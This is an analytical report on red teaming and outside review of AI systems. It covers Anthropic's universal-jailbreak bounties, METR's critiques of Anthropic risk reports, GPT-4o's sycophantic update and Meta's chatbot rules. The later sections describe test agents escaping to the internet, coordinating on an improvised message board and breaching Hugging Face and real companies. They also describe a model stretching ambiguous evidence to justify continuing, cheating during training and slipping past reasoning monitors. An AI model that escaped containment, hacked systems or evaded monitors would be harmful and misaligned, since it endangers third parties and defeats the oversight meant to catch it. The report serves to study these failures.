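Anthropic has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack classifiers that block harmful requests and answers. The first of two exercises compared here, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), was by invitation. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get a model to answer nearly all harmful questions in a field. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

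About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, of which nine answered more than six of the ten questions and none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model would give, no report answered more than five.

Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the tester had benefited from an error in Anthropic's setup that let through up to 128 tokens of text after the classifier had flagged an answer. Nobody had asked the testers to look for that error. Sharma and colleagues also found that many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the automated grader, for example by getting very long answers that touched on enough of the expected topics to earn points. Some apparent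 successes were therefore measurement failures, and the classifiers may have been stronger than the scores suggest.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of them used what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another came close to one.

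The invited experts found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, and the public found one in 3,700 hours. These results are compatible with two equally strong systems and two equally good groups of attackers, so they don't show that the public was better or that the second system was weaker. If each hour is treated as a trial, which is crude, the 3/n upper bound for the first exercise is one universal jailbreak in about 1,600 hours. At that rate, the public round would have produced two or three.

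The exercises also differed in ways that could have affected the result. In the public round, people could use an automated grader as often as they liked to check whether an answer had passed, while the invited testers mostly had one retry after feedback. Anthropic says the grader made attacks easier than in real life, where a criminal would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. The invited testers also faced a very strict prototype, which refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. By the public round, Anthropic had developed a version that refused far less, so the public may have faced a less strict system.

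The first exercise is a good example of why it is risky to stop testing after a clean result. The developer had hired experienced people, offered them a lot of money and given them two months, yet a universal jailbreak was found within a week of the developer opening a similar system to the public.

### Why success rates rarely compare

The table shows what each AI exercise counted. The two Crucible figures differ by a factor of about 25, even though they come from the same attempts.

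| Exercise | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crucible, by attempt | One message revealed the hidden text | 2.0% of attempts |
| Crucible, by person and challenge | A user eventually solved the challenge | 48.8% of pairs |
| Anthropic's invited testers | One report answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model | None of 113 reports |
| Anthropic's public round | A participant got detailed answers to all eight questions | 4 of 339 participants, one with a universal jailbreak |
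| Arlington | A new way past a safeguard | 139, with no number of attempts |

The choice of attacks can affect the results more than the system being tested. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the invited testers' prompts on a model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers, and about 14 per cent succeeded. On a later version of the same model, also without classifiers, 86 per cent of program-generated prompts succeeded. The difference came largely from the prompts. The researchers had removed generated prompts that failed even on an unrestricted model, whereas the human testers had often disguised their questions so heavily that an unrestricted model gave a useful answer only about 16 per cent of the time.

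Organisers also set different thresholds. For the generated prompts, an answer had to cover at least 25 per cent of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, instead of earning half that answer's score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later test of the same kind of defence, went back to 50 per cent but used eight questions. Its query total includes only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5 per cent of the time, because others might have been using the free access for something else. This exclusion is sensible, but it changes the denominator of any rate calculated per query.

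A fair comparison of internal and external testers would give both teams the same version of a system, the same access and the same amount of time. Judges who did not know which team had submitted each finding would score it by rules set in advance and match duplicates to measure the overlap. To test whether outsiders think differently, the organisers would also have to let both teams look for risks that were not on a preset list. None of the AI exercises here made such a comparison. They show that outsiders can find failures in systems that developers have already tested, but they do not show what share of those failures the developer's own staff would have found.

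A contest's rules can also exclude the findings that matter most. In 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new vulnerabilities in two models it had released for anyone to download. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that it was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about, or whether it had dealt with them. A contest that rewards only new vulnerabilities gives people no reason to report one that the developer already knows about and has decided to accept.

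## Cases in which outside reviewers found what developers had missed

Someone who reviews a developer's risk report sees why the developer thinks the product is safe, which contest entrants don't, and can therefore question the developer's decisions as well as its model. The reviewer also has a written statement of what the developer believed before anyone else looked, which the exercises in Arlington and on Crucible lacked. The fullest records come from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 and 2026.

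### The survey behind a "very low" risk

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covered automated research and development, among other risks. A model that could do researchers' work might speed up progress in cyberwarfare, or in AI itself, enough to upset the balance of power. The danger would be greater if the model had harmful goals. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet fully automate researchers' work.

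The company listed five sources of evidence, and most had become less useful as its models improved. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite of research problems. On another suite it scored 0.613, just above a "rule-out threshold" of 0.6. A score below that threshold was supposed to show that a model could not match an entry-level researcher, while a score above it leaves the question open. The model also solved about 21 of 45 hard programming problems. Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady. The fifth source was a survey of 16 technical employees.

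In a survey, Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if the company improved the software around it. Anthropic set the threshold at a probability above 50 per cent and reported that no respondent believed the model met it. The conclusion of the risk report's section on automated R&D rested mainly on this result, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). METR had asked about the survey and received the list of questions, which was not public.

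The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at zero. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it and had judged the model correctly, their answers could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people write down any percentage.

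Five of the 16 had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic sent them direct messages, and wrote in the model's system card that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up selectively with people whose answers implied a higher risk could distort the result even if nobody felt pressured, because some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, and nobody prompted them to reconsider. METR thought employees might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, and had no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

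One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and the published result counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR (2026) classed the miscount as a significant issue. One answer in 16 would not have changed Anthropic's conclusion, but "none of the participants" overstated the result.

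METR raised several lesser problems with the survey. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards in Anthropic's safety policy, and employees read in the introduction that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The sample was also small. If the 16 had been chosen at random from the technical staff and all had said no, up to about 17 per cent of the staff could still have disagreed, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/n bound.

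A bigger sample would not have settled whether employees can judge such things. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work. The employees' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, which gives some support to this scepticism, though some of the spread may reflect different jobs.

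METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

Anthropic could not have known about those months of public use when it decided to release the model. The argument also resembles the "it worked last time" reasoning that Rehberger criticised, but it is sounder here because people would probably notice if a model could replace researchers.

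### Which kinds of miss these were

The survey's answer options, selective follow-up and leading wording all kept it from revealing the risk, just as switching off outgoing mail did in the e-mail test.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could become much faster even if people still chose the direction of the research, while AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Anthropic had thought of this risk, as its recommendations for the industry, quoted in the same section, cover models that "dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. But it had hardly tested for it. Its only direct evidence about acceleration was the estimate of the pace of progress, in which it had low confidence. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would give early warning of automation in other sciences. METR thought this likely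 but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence from several fields.

The passed threshold comes closest to a risk that an organisation has seen and accepted. Anthropic set a limit, the model exceeded it, and Anthropic then relied on other evidence to conclude that the risk was very low. NASA's engineers similarly found new reasons for confidence each time the O-rings exceeded an earlier estimate. But Anthropic published the score and acknowledged that the capability was becoming harder to rule out, and one score does not establish a pattern. The threshold may also have been too low, because it was based on the test designer's judgement. METR noted that models had outgrown most of the company's tests of autonomy, but it did not list the passed threshold among its objections.

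None of METR's findings was a risk that nobody had thought of, which is unsurprising for reviewers who start from the developer's own text.

Anthropic had reviewed the report internally and gave METR that review along with the survey questions, but the text METR examined still contained the miscount. The internal review was not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company's reviewers missed the problem or raised it and were overruled. Better reviewers would help in the first case, but in the second the reviewers would need more authority.

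METR received the extra material on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions of its review on 27 April. The original version covers the report as it stood, and the updated version covers the report as METR expected Anthropic to correct it. The updated version omits two objections, one about the miscount and one about the missing word "modest". The survey had asked employees to assume "modest" improvements to the software around the model, and leaving out that word made the result sound slightly stronger. The objections to the survey's design remained because employees had already answered it, so correcting the report couldn't resolve them.

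### The pilot sabotage report

METR had reviewed a different argument the year before. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts and internal documents and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing.

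Anthropic relied partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to detect deception. But if training penalises a model for writing down a harmful plan, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and still carry it out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledges that training probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning.

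METR asked Anthropic a specific question that the company had agreed to answer, and Anthropic's staff found that their earlier statement was doubtful. METR ran no experiment to discover this. The case is good evidence that outsiders can correct a developer's beliefs about its own model, but the correction depended on the developer investigating honestly.

METR tried to guard against misleading answers from Anthropic by interviewing employees who had not seen what the company had told it. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

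An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. The number of problems Anthropic fixed can't be worked out from the fall in the total from 23 to 12, because some of the 12 were new. If four were new, for example, 15 of the original 23 had gone. METR also raised some problems in conversation or in other documents, and Anthropic dealt with some of those, so they may not appear in either total. An issue can also be dropped without a fix if the developer supplies missing evidence or persuades the reviewer that the objection was wrong.

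Anthropic writes that its edits to the report after the first full draft were meant to clarify the existing situation and did not focus on introducing new safeguards. The shorter list is therefore evidence that the report became more accurate, but not that Opus 4 became safer.

The three significant issues that remained were about the strength of the argument:

- The model might be able to hide harmful goals without ever mentioning them in its chain of thought.
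- It might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for deception and harmful goals, and behave well during them.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of a future model.

METR also thought that Anthropic had given too much weight to the 2025 auditing game. The planted behaviour was so common and easy to trigger that finding it was weak evidence that the company would notice a subtle or rare one.

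### What the internal team contributed

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is an internal red team for such arguments. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from the project describes the team's part in the pilot. The team had the same information as the people who wrote the report. It checked their facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote a critique. Like METR, it disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

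METR received a draft of this internal critique soon after it began its own review. This sensibly saved METR from repeating work, but it makes the two sets of findings impossible to separate. Some of METR's objections may have come from the internal team or built on its points, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many problems both missed.

Anthropic (2025) writes that the main authors largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some disagreements. Nobody planted the faults in this report, so there is no list of known faults to show which side was right. The finding about training pressure is easier to attribute, because METR records the company's first answer, METR's request for details and the revision that followed.

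### Faults in the systems themselves

In 2026 Anthropic wrote a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR noted some low-severity misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. This gave METR the impression that similar behaviour might remain undetected.

METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, and said that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are less reassuring about sabotage than about automated research, because a model that sabotaged its developer's work would have a reason to avoid the attention that a model able to replace researchers would attract.

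The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The product can use websites on a customer's behalf, so a security flaw in it can matter more than a bad answer from a chatbot. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that nobody could exploit the vulnerabilities, but CAISI showed that an attacker could. If CAISI had only described the vulnerabilities without demonstrating an attack, the company might have recorded both as harmless.

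Reviewers can also learn from each other. During the pilot sabotage review, Anthropic gave METR permission to talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. Without such permission, a confidentiality agreement might prevent an evaluator from sharing what it saw. Observations of an early version may not hold for the released model, but they give the next team an idea of what to check.

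### A review from public evidence

The critics of Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.1 had much less evidence to examine. Anthropic had judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. In September 2026, outside critics examined the published evidence and agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross the threshold.

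Their objections resembled METR's to the staff survey. Anthropic's judgement relied heavily on the subjective opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback about chemical weapons. An automated test compared the model with people on a difficult biological task, but the critics estimated that the people's resources were worth two to ten times the model's. The model might therefore have done better with a larger computing budget, so the critics asked Anthropic to increase the budget or publish how the score changed with it.

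If the critics were right about the budget, this was another test that could not show the full risk. But they could say only that the result might be too low, because they couldn't look at the test records or ask Anthropic to run the model for longer. METR, by contrast, could establish which questions the survey contained and which answers it allowed.

The critics were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its private evidence on chemical and biological risk, where the judgement depended most on a few people's opinions. The company had given outside evaluators a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine other risks, such as those from the model acting autonomously.

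### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, two developers let outside evaluators work within their companies. An employee of METR, a safety non-profit, spent three weeks in February and March testing Anthropic's monitoring, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each had one researcher at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found new weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring.

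OpenAI let the two researchers see internal code and documentation and speak to some of its technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. These restrictions address AI companies' real worry that an evaluator could take secrets to a competitor, but they may also make it harder for employees to speak freely to evaluators.

Reviewers probably could not have found these weaknesses just by reading a risk report. Anthropic's pilot report, for instance, based its conclusion partly on monitoring, but its readers could not try to defeat the monitors. The OpenAI exercise covered the system only as it stood on or before 21 July. The company was expanding the system at the time, so its staff might have found and repaired some of the weaknesses without help.

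OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in its live products. METR and Redwood had not verified this. rud.is reports that Anthropic had patched only some of its vulnerabilities.

### Control over what the reviewers publish

Each of these reviews depended on confidential material, and each company had some say over what the reviewers could publish. The table compares the terms, including those of METR's 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot's terms appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

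| Review | What the reviewers could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, Anthropic, 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, answers to questions | Anthropic read the review before publication and changed nothing |
| Automated-research section, Anthropic, 2026 | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | Anthropic could redact or veto the review; METR could disclose that redactions had occurred, and there were none |
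| Four-company pilot, 2026 | Internal models with their chains of thought, non-public evidence | Companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 | Internal code and documentation, some technical staff | A broad public summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions |

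It is hard to show evaluators anything useful without giving the developer the power to redact secrets. In the pilot sabotage review, METR and Anthropic had an informal understanding that the company would check for leaks but would not need to approve the conclusions. METR reported that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

The general veto in the 2026 review gave Anthropic a broader power. METR accepted it because the process was still a pilot, and wants future agreements to cover only redactions. Even an unused veto might benefit a company, if reviewers soften a criticism because they fear losing the whole publication. Anthropic did let METR say publicly, at any point, that it was reviewing the report, so people could have known that a review was missing if Anthropic had blocked it.

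Readers of the OpenAI summary have less protection than readers of the four-company pilot report, because they can't tell where something was removed or how much it mattered. In the pilot, METR was able to state that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted except where the report noted it. OpenAI itself received a 61-page report, but the evaluators gave its critics and customers few details. Some secrecy about unfixed weaknesses is reasonable, but the redactions could have been marked without revealing their contents. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

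METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic during the pilot, so it avoided one of the pressures on the auditors in Gujarat. But Anthropic still chose its reviewer and decided what to show it. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, can request an outside review of a risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) pointed out that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

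### How far the cases can be generalised

These cases show that outsiders can find what a developer has missed, but not how often they do. Nobody keeps a register of all outside reviews, and a company has little reason to announce one that found nothing. The reviews that found the most embarrassing problems may also have stayed private. These omissions would bias any estimate of that frequency in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which bias is larger.

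Anthropic appears in most of the cases because it invited reviews and allowed METR to publish them. A developer that invited no outside reviewers would not appear here, though its risk reports might contain many more mistakes.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews described here. The company's judgement may have been better than its evidence. Reviewers may also find it easier to criticise a survey than to tell the company that gave them access that its model is dangerous. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The later report also covered newer models, so the change does not prove that METR was wrong to agree about Opus 4.6.

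An outside review also gives no assurance about the parts of a report it doesn't cover. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic listed, among its safeguards, classifiers that block dangerous requests. The company later disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models through those platforms in that period, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

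## Cases in which red teaming missed the risk

In four cases from 2025 and 2026, AI developers had testers, written rules or alarms that might have exposed a risk, but the risk still reached the public or other companies' computers. In most of these cases, someone had noticed a sign of trouble beforehand. Not all of the testing was red teaming in the strict sense, and in some cases there is no evidence that anyone had asked a red team to examine the part that failed.

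### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the company's usual checks before a model update. Staff run automated evaluations of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. They also run safety evaluations, which at the time dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause. Experienced model designers talk to the model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks", which were the closest of these checks to an open-ended search. Finally, an A/B test compares the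 reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. OpenAI red-teams frontier models and products that bring new risks, but its account mentions no red teaming of the sycophantic update.

OpenAI already knew about the risk. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work had not become part of the release process, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some of the designers said the new version felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them identified the problem as sycophancy.

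OpenAI then had to weigh vague unease about the update against good test results, and it released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake, because the company trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over the judgment of the people who had used the model.

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably favoured agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also count those ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they use the product. A company that trains a model to win approval and then measures approval will probably get a good result whether or not the answers are good for users. OpenAI had also tested many of the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it believes that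 together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had therefore considered the risk but not tested for it, and the A/B test could not have shown it. The company spent two days watching how people used the new version, decided that something was wrong, and began to restore the old one on 28 April.

It is hard to judge whether OpenAI should have held the update back because its testers felt uneasy, since it has not said how often they had felt the same about earlier updates that turned out fine. A company that stopped for every hunch might never release anything. But OpenAI could have tested this hunch, for example by sending the old and new versions of the model the same 200 messages from users with bad plans and counting how often each version praised the plan. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let testers'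 judgement block a release even when the measurements look good.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* revealed an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the passage quoted by Willison, it ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. The rules made it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play. They also allowed the chatbots to generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

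Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to the Reuters story carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them.

Suppose a red team had tested the chatbots against these standards. Testers pose as children in 1,000 conversations, and in 150 of them the chatbot flirts without describing any sexual action. Under the rule, all 1,000 conversations are compliant, so the testers report a violation rate of zero to management. The test records include the flirting, but the testers have no category for reporting it. Hiring more testers would not change the result, and a judge model applying the same standards would only reach it faster.

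Only a team free to criticise the standards could have reported the problem, and Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to have this wider role. Reuters reported on the document rather than on test results, so it is unknown whether any of Meta's testers objected.

The risk was written down and approved, so it belongs with those that an organisation has seen and accepted. But there is no evidence that Meta's limits loosened gradually, as NASA's did before the Challenger accident. Meta has since said that the passage was an error. US senator Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, called its inclusion in the document inexplicable. The document was long, so some approvers may never have read the passage, or each may have assumed that a colleague in another department had dealt with it.

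In either case, four approvals did not amount to four independent checks. If each of four reviewers had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing and objecting to the passage, all four would let it through only about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). Reviewers who share an assumption are much more likely to all let it through. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, pointed to one possible assumption when she told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it. Meta had years of practice deciding which posts to allow, and its staff may have applied the same habits to a product that writes the material itself.

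Meta had also received an outside warning from Markey, who had urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots. Doing so would have removed the risk even if no one had found the passage.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how well the model can hack. In one test, ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a known software flaw to exploit. The agents are supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI also turns off some of the safeguards that customers get, to measure the model's full ability.

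In July 2026, agents in this test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. The test itself caused this harm, and most of the agents' activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a risk process built around release decisions would not have applied to it.

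OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks. The table is based on the company's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The news did not reach the leaders who later handled the July response |
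| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to agents in ExploitGym using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | They shut the service down, removed the agents' access and fixed the known weaknesses |
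| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | They stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The decision on 27 June is the best evidence that someone treated a warning as routine. The responders knew that the agents were communicating through a channel that nobody had given them, but let the test continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe networks, so the responders took the alert as a sign that the test was working and accepted the risk as normal.

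But a single decision doesn't establish the gradual pattern that Vaughan described. The July response also doesn't look like indifference, since staff took the service offline the same day. They treated the problem as a security fault, repaired it and restarted the evaluations two days later, although nobody in charge understood why the agents were communicating or what else they might do.

The rest of the record fits Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy better. At least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board before 5 July, but the leaders handling the response that day did not know it existed. Each group had only part of the information, and that part was less alarming by itself. Information about the candidates was divided in a similar way in the hidden-profile experiments.

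Some warnings were in data that nobody had examined closely enough. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that, during a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI already knew of this risk, having studied this kind of cheating for a decade. The company also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A reviewer who had asked why more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved might have found a fault in the test before the agents started looking for ways around it.

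OpenAI concedes in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that statement. An earlier response might have prevented the attack, but the July repairs show that a response could also fail.

Press reports suggest the company had more explicit warnings. According to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, the Financial Times reported that after tests in which models escaped their environments, someone warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to "a breakaway hacking incident". If that warning reached somebody with the power to stop the tests, the case is closer to the Challenger disaster than OpenAI's account suggests.

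OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the incidents during training or OpenAI's own handling of the case. The only public account of what OpenAI's staff did about the warnings is therefore the company's own.

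OpenAI has since changed its process so that monitoring is to alert staff within 30 minutes and unresolved problems will automatically pause the work, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have had to resolve the problem to keep the test running, rather than find a reason to stop it.

### Test environments that nobody had tested

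OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. It had 141,006 runs of cyber evaluations in which a model might have reached the internet, and within another day it had found three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations. None of the three organisations had contacted Anthropic, and the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

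The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a contractor, had built the environments. Anthropic's instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed:

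- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and took credentials and several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

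Anthropic had hired an outside specialist to help test its models, but neither company had confirmed that the test was sealed off. Each may have assumed that the other had.

Reading a sample of test records would probably not have exposed the problem. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 records at random would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. It would have been far easier to try opening an outside web page from inside each environment before the test began, which would have shown that the internet was available. Anthropic lists such validation, along with watching the tests as they ran, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

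Zvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for leaving models unsupervised without first having the models try their best to break out. OpenAI now similarly recommends that organisations continuously use AI agents to attack their own defences. Such attacks would have easily exposed Anthropic's open connection. OpenAI's agents, however, used previously unknown flaws, so a red team would have needed comparable skill to find them. An AI red team with that skill could also escape during the exercise, so somebody would have to watch it.

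Anthropic's first search missed an incident in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems. Staff found it in August while preparing records for METR to review. The AI agent they had relied on to search the records had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

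The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on the model's actions until it became unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and was reckless about the harm.

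Anthropic had seen milder forms of this misbehaviour and described them publicly, but its pre-release audits had not revealed anything this severe. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted area. When researchers built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Even a small sample would have revealed behaviour that common, but the auditors missed it because they had not created the situation that produced it.

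An automated reviewer might have missed the incident even with a record of it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors caught the other two incidents they were tested on but missed this one, because they treated Mythos 5's environment as simulated based on the reasoning it had written.

Nobody had tested for the open connection, although it was a familiar danger. The audits did test the models' behaviour, but in ways that could not show how badly the models would act in an ambiguous environment.

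Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems in pre-release tests, and Anthropic mentions a similar incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its testing of Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* summarises cases from the summer as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. An external tester can bring independence, but if several developers hire the same one, a single mistake can affect all of their results, which will then seem to confirm each other.

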